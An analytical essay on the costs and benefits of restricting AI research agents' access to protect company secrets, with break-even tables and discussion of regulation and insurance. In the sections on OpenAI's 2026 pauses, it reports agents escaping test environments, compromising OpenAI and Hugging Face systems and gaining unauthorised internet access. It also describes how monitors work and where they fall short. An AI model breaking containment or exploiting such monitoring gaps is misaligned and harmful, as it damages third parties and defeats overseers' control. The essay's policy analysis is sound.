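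## Will AI companies accept the cost?

AI companies will probably accept restrictions that slow their agents only slightly. They are likely to resist strict compartments, which slow research every day to prevent a theft that might never happen. A known theft or a legal requirement could change this. OpenAI accepted serious delays in 2026, when it twice paused training of its most advanced models, but it did so in response to break-ins by its own agents rather than to protect secrets.

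### What a company would slow down

Besides writing most of the code at Anthropic, agents have begun to produce algorithmic insights. In a July 2026 post, OpenAI describes an internal model's work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model significantly improved the result by developing a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, called PowerCool. According to *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026), OpenAI had also used the model for mathematical work that led to the disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry.

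If agents do less, research doesn't necessarily slow by the same proportion, because it also depends on computing time and extra workers often try similar ideas. One simple assumption is that research speed varies with the square root of effective labour (the combined useful work of people and agents). A company that loses 20% of its effective labour would then lose about 11% of its speed, since √0.8 ≈ 0.89. The square root is only a guess. The loss might be 6% if speed depended less on labour, for example because chips were the main bottleneck, or 14% if it depended more.

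The slowdown also depends on how much of the work agents do. If AI multiplies staff output by four, as Anthropic's researchers typically estimate, agents in effect do three-quarters of the work. The table assumes that a restriction cuts agents' output by a fifth and leaves people's output unchanged.

| Agents' share of effective labour | Total labour lost | Research speed lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4% | 2% |
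| 75% | 15% | 8% |
| 95% | 19% | 10% |

The same restriction therefore reduces speed five times as much when agents do nearly all the work as when they do a fifth of it. A company that imposes compartments while its agents do little of the work may find the compartments much harder to tolerate later.

### A visible cost and an invisible benefit

Staff notice a restriction whenever an agent can't open a file or has to wait for an answer, but nobody sees the thefts it prevents. Suppose compartments cut the yearly chance of a serious theft from 30% to 10%. The chance of a year without one then rises from 70% to 90%. Because such a year was likely anyway, managers who know which projects finished late can't tell from one year without a theft whether the compartments helped.

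A company may not notice a successful theft either. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, estimates that an attacker could steal a useful share of a company's latest insights by taking only about one kilobyte a month, whereas stealing a leading model's weights means taking about two terabytes. An alarm that detects large transfers would therefore miss the theft of insights, even though it would catch the theft of weights. Dean thought in April 2025 that a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might buy important insights.

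Competition makes the choice harder. A company that restricts its agents when its rivals don't will certainly lose some ground, while the theft it fears may never happen. Dean expected American companies to give security a low priority in 2025 because the Chinese company DeepSeek had published a model close to the best American ones. The American companies therefore had less of a lead to protect and would gain more by giving their staff broad access.

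### A break-even example

Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival, and a restriction slows its research by 10% for 12 months, so it loses 1.2 months of progress. Without the restriction, an attacker might steal the company's insights and pass them to the rival, which would then catch up completely. The restriction is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6 = 0.2), for example from 30% to 10%.

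The table shows how the required cut changes with the slowdown and the size of the lead.

| Slowdown for 12 months | Three-month lead | Six-month lead | Twelve-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 10% | 40 points | 20 points | 10 points |
| 20% | 80 points | 40 points | 20 points |

A company with a long lead has much more reason to restrict its agents than one that is barely ahead. The table also supports narrow restrictions. If hiding only a few of its best insights slows a company's research by 2%, a fairly small reduction in risk justifies hiding them.

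A company that thinks theft is unlikely will reject a 10% slowdown, because no restriction can cut a 15% chance of theft by the required 20 points. If a theft would erase only part of the company's lead, so that the rival gained three months instead of six, the restriction would have to cut the chance by 40 points.

On the other hand, the example may overstate how much the restriction must reduce the risk of theft for a company that cares only about staying ahead. The restriction shortens the company's lead from 6 months to 4.8, but this makes no difference if a theft would have wiped out the lead anyway. If the chance of theft is 60%, cutting it to 50% is enough to offset the shorter lead, since the expected lead is 2.4 months either way (6 × 0.4 = 4.8 × 0.5). The full 20-point reduction would be necessary only if the restriction eliminated the risk. A company that also values its own progress,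 for example because better models bring in more customers, should use the simpler calculation.

A theft can also harm people outside the company. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some insights might make it easier to build models with dangerous capabilities. Suppose the harm to everyone else is as bad as losing another 12 months of the company's progress. The total loss from a theft is then 18 months, and the restriction is worthwhile overall if it cuts the chance of theft by about 7 percentage points.

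If the restriction actually cuts the chance by 10 points, the company loses 1.2 months of progress and avoids an average loss of only 0.6 months, so it has reason to refuse. But everyone else avoids a loss equivalent to 1.2 months, so the company would be rejecting a restriction that does more good than harm. This calculation leaves out how slower research affects the public, which could be harmed by delays to useful products or helped by having more time to deal with the risks of AI.

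### Where experts and forecasters disagree

RAND's experts strongly agreed that companies need compartments to protect insights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found much less agreement on measures that would seriously reduce productivity. Whether they emphasised security or its expense, experts generally accepted that strong security was necessary and would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether the benefits justified the expense for a particular organisation. In the break-even example, this means they disagreed about how much a restriction reduces the risk and how much the lead is worth, and security experts have no special knowledge of the lead's value.

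Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to place little burden on a company. ISL3 would noticeably limit its flexibility but probably still suit an ordinary business. ISL4 and ISL5 would change how it operates, and ISL5 allows no exceptions even when critical systems fail. Few companies would volunteer for ISL5, since an agent investigating a failed training run would have to keep to the compartments while thousands of chips stood idle.

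In *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 series of essays, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that American AI companies invest too little in secrecy. A security measure that slows research by 10% might hurt a company that adopts it alone, but Aschenbrenner thinks the country would benefit if every company did. He reasons that keeping a lead that grows at 90% of its previous speed is better than letting China steal the entire lead.

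The argument about competition is convincing, but comparing 90% with nothing assumes that insights are certain to leak without the restriction and safe with it. The restriction only lowers the probability of a leak, and if it lowers it very little, it may not be worth a 10% slowdown.

Aschenbrenner's comparison with trading firms is better evidence that companies can accept secrecy. People in the industry told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet these firms keep their secrets. They have a strong incentive to do so because a leaked trading strategy may stop making money at once. An AI company that loses an insight still has its models, customers and chips, so it may not be harmed as quickly.

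In a forecast accompanying *AI 2027*, a scenario of how AI might develop, Dean predicted that automation would make secrecy easier. Dean estimated that about 2,000 employees of the leading American company would have access to a substantial share of its latest insights through 2026. As AI took over more of the research, the company could reduce that number to about 200 in 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year.

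This would reduce the risk from spies, but not eliminate it. Dean assumed that up to 1% of employees with such access might be working for a foreign government. If each of 200 people has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, the chance that at least one is compromised is 87%. For 100 people, it is 63%. This is one reason why, in the forecast, the company doesn't reach the highest level of protection for its insights until 2028.

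A company loses less by restricting people's access when agents do their work, but the agents still need the code and results that those people used. The forecast is for the number of employees with access and doesn't cover agents. A company could match it exactly by shutting out 1,800 employees while giving its agents access to every repository. An attacker who took over one of those agents could then learn more than most of the excluded employees ever knew.

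Agents also give companies a reason to be more open internally. A person can read only a small part of what colleagues write, so access to everything used to have limited value. An agent can search all of it for each task, and may find that one team's failed experiment explains another team's strange result. A company with 20 teams has 190 pairs of teams that might help each other. If it puts the teams into four compartments of five, only 40 of those pairs share a compartment.

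Most of the lost pairs would probably never have produced anything important. In Schmidgall and Moor's experiment, for example, reading other teams' papers improved the final result only slightly. But if agents become better at combining distant results, openness will become more valuable. A stolen insight will also become more valuable, because a rival's agents could make better use of it. Automation could therefore lead companies towards either stricter compartments or fewer of them, depending on which effect is larger and whether managers notice it.

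### What OpenAI gave up in 2026

Before its main pauses, OpenAI had already stopped using one model internally because of safety and alignment failures. The model, which had developed PowerCool, was a very productive research agent, and the company went without it until July. It then chose to restore limited access under monitoring instead of removing the model permanently.

OpenAI imposed the larger restrictions after a more serious incident in July, when its models escaped their test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and compromised systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. OpenAI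 restored a limited way of executing code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other work case by case.

For two weeks, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold in late August. The company reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) estimated that computing for the investigation alone cost between $4 million and $15 million. The delay to research probably cost a company of OpenAI's size far more.

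A second pause began in September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that an agent gained unauthorised internet access on 20 September, despite the improvements OpenAI had announced in August. OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models until it had strengthened its systems further. Training had resumed by 23 October, about four weeks after OpenAI announced the pause (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

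If both pauses had stopped all research, OpenAI would have lost about 11.5% of a year's progress over the six weeks, slightly more than the 10% slowdown in the break-even example. The actual loss was probably smaller, because smaller training runs and other research continued during the first pause. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also temporarily stopped some advanced training. Anthropic later cut off internet access for its evaluations.

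OpenAI resumed training with a new offline environment for training and testing its most advanced models, which it describes in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练 切断互联网访问以防意外* (2026), the models will remain offline until OpenAI judges that its safeguards are strong enough. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed isolated environments during research and close monitoring of internal use among its standard protections. OpenAI's agents can therefore work again, but many of the new limits on how they work remain.

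### The price of monitoring

OpenAI has published a useful figure for only one of these measures, monitoring. It estimates that monitoring requires computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use to run, though this varies a lot between workloads. Small detectors check the model's internal activity at every token. When they flag something suspicious, larger automated investigators examine the model's actions and its available reasoning.

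If a company has a fixed amount of inference compute and monitors all of it, agents can do 83% as much work as before, because the same work takes 1.2 times as much compute (1 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.83). If agents supplied all the effective labour, research would slow by about 9% under the square-root assumption. OpenAI's loss should be smaller, because people still do some of the work and the monitoring requirement doesn't cover every model. In August it covered reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tool use for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all tool use by the stronger Astra model.

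This still suggests that a leading company will accept a fairly large continuing cost for safety. But companies may accept monitoring more readily than compartments, because they can offset the cost of monitoring by buying more chips. An agent that needs a hidden training recipe can't replace it with extra compute unless it can rediscover the recipe.

A company might also use monitoring instead of compartments, since OpenAI's system already looks for data theft and unauthorised access, but monitoring alone is a weak substitute. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should stop the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. An agent could send a few lines of pseudocode out of the company in less than a second. Monitoring protects insights much better when the agent also has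 no route to the internet.

### Protections that OpenAI hadn't applied

OpenAI already had some protections that could have limited the July incident. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the evaluations ran without many of the safeguards on the company's public products. When OpenAI later repeated one of the evaluations with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than 100-fold.

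OpenAI's monitors also weren't running on these evaluations, although they covered many important training runs and most internal use of coding agents. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

Cost may not have been the reason for these gaps. OpenAI wanted to find out what its models could do with fewer safeguards, and it expected the test environment to contain the models. But the incident shows that a company may protect the version of a model its customers use more carefully than the version its researchers use. If companies treat secrecy the same way, they may exempt the agents with the most access from formal compartments.

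People also hesitated to interrupt the work. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), staff on call saw an early warning but decided not to stop an evaluation. OpenAI has since acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signs. As in the break-even example, the staff had to choose between a certain interruption and a harm that might not happen. They may have judged the risk reasonably given what they knew, but their decision shows why a company can't rely on individual staff to weigh a rare danger against the day's work.

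### Safety limits and secrecy limits

OpenAI's pauses are good evidence that a company will give up research time after a visible failure. The July incident harmed another company, became public and gave OpenAI reason to expect more incidents if it did nothing. The theft of an insight might have none of these effects. The thief has strong reason to keep quiet, and the company may learn about the theft only when a rival's model improves, or never.

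The pauses are also weak evidence of whether OpenAI would hide its own code from its agents. An offline agent can still search the code, results and experiment history the company gives it, and OpenAI's safety measures did not need to remove that access.

Safety measures can nevertheless reduce the added burden of secrecy. OpenAI has reduced its systems' permanent permissions, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and improved its security logs. These changes resemble parts of ISL3 and ISL4. If a company already trains models offline to contain them, keeping the same workloads offline to protect secrets adds no further burden. If safety measures slow research by 8% and adding compartments would raise that to 10%, the company should weigh only the extra 2 percentage points against the benefit of better secrecy.

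That extra slowdown could still be large for compartments that hide useful files. A company that has just lost several weeks to safety problems may also be less willing to slow its research again. OpenAI's conduct doesn't show which reaction is more likely.

### What could change the decision

#### A known theft

A company would have the clearest reason to change its policy if it knew of a theft. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI thinks it's being watched*, reports that OpenAI tightened its internal controls, including its information tents, because it suspected DeepSeek of distillation (training a model on another model's answers). The suspicion was apparently enough for OpenAI to restrict its own employees, even though compartments would do little to prevent distillation, since a rival can get the answers through the public product.

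A known theft would raise the company's estimate of the risk. Suppose a restriction is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by at least 10 percentage points. Managers who thought that chance was 5% would have no reason to accept it, but they might if a theft persuaded them that the chance was 30%. The restriction would come too late to protect the stolen insight, but it would help protect later ones.

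Waiting for a theft is also risky because the strictest protections take a long time to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that the isolated facilities required at ISL5 could take years. A company can change agents' permissions much faster than it can build a facility, so it might impose hastily designed restrictions on agents before the physical protections were finished. Aschenbrenner argues that companies will lose less productivity if they improve security gradually than if the government forces them to do everything at once.

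#### Government requirements

A government could make restrictions more acceptable to companies by imposing them on every company in the country. No domestic rival could then gain an advantage by leaving its agents unrestricted, though foreign companies still could. Companies may also need government help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think companies might be unable to introduce some ISL4 and ISL5 measures alone, and the security professionals Dean cites largely agreed that the highest level would require government assistance.

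The incidents of 2026 have increased political interest in regulation. Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) describes renewed efforts by American lawmakers to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Judging by its name, the bill would be about stopping dangerous systems, so companies could probably comply without hiding any code from their agents. A law on secrecy would need to specify other things, such as which insights a company must protect and whether an agent counts as a person with access. If it limited only the number of employees with access, companies could give more of the work to agents with unrestricted access.

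#### Insurance

Insurance could put a dollar value on the invisible benefit of secrecy, which managers could then compare with its cost. Suppose an insurer promised to pay $1 billion after a serious theft, and compartments reduced the yearly chance of one from 5% to 2%. The insurer's expected payment would fall by $30 million a year, so it could offer a discount of up to that amount, giving the company a direct financial reason to accept a small slowdown.

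Such a policy would be difficult to write. Insurers usually estimate risks from past claims, but companies have good reason to conceal thefts of insights and may not detect them. The company would also have to prove the theft and show how much its lead had been worth. An insurer might refuse to cover attacks by foreign governments, which are the main reason to adopt ISL4 or ISL5.

#### Common rules among rivals

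Companies that fear falling behind competitors could agree to adopt the same restrictions. This would help most when several of them have discovered the same insight, because an attacker needs to steal it from only one. If three companies each have an independent 20% chance of having it stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft is about 49%. That chance falls only to 39% if one company reduces its risk to 5%, but to 14% if all three do. A company acting alone would therefore accept all the drawbacks of its restrictions and get much less protection.

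Companies that agreed to restrict their agents' access would still be tempted to cheat. If every company accepts a 10% slowdown, one that secretly gives its agents full access gains 1.2 months a year on the others. It may also expect the others' restrictions to keep attackers away from most copies of the insight. Competition law could also make companies wary of agreeing to slow down together.

Outside audits could make it harder for companies to cheat on agreed access rules. An auditor could compare the rules with a company's file permissions and a sample of its agents' logs, without reading the protected files. This should be easier than checking what employees tell one another, because software enforces an agent's permissions and can record everything it opens. The auditor would still need to confirm that the logs covered every agent, including those running in internal tests.
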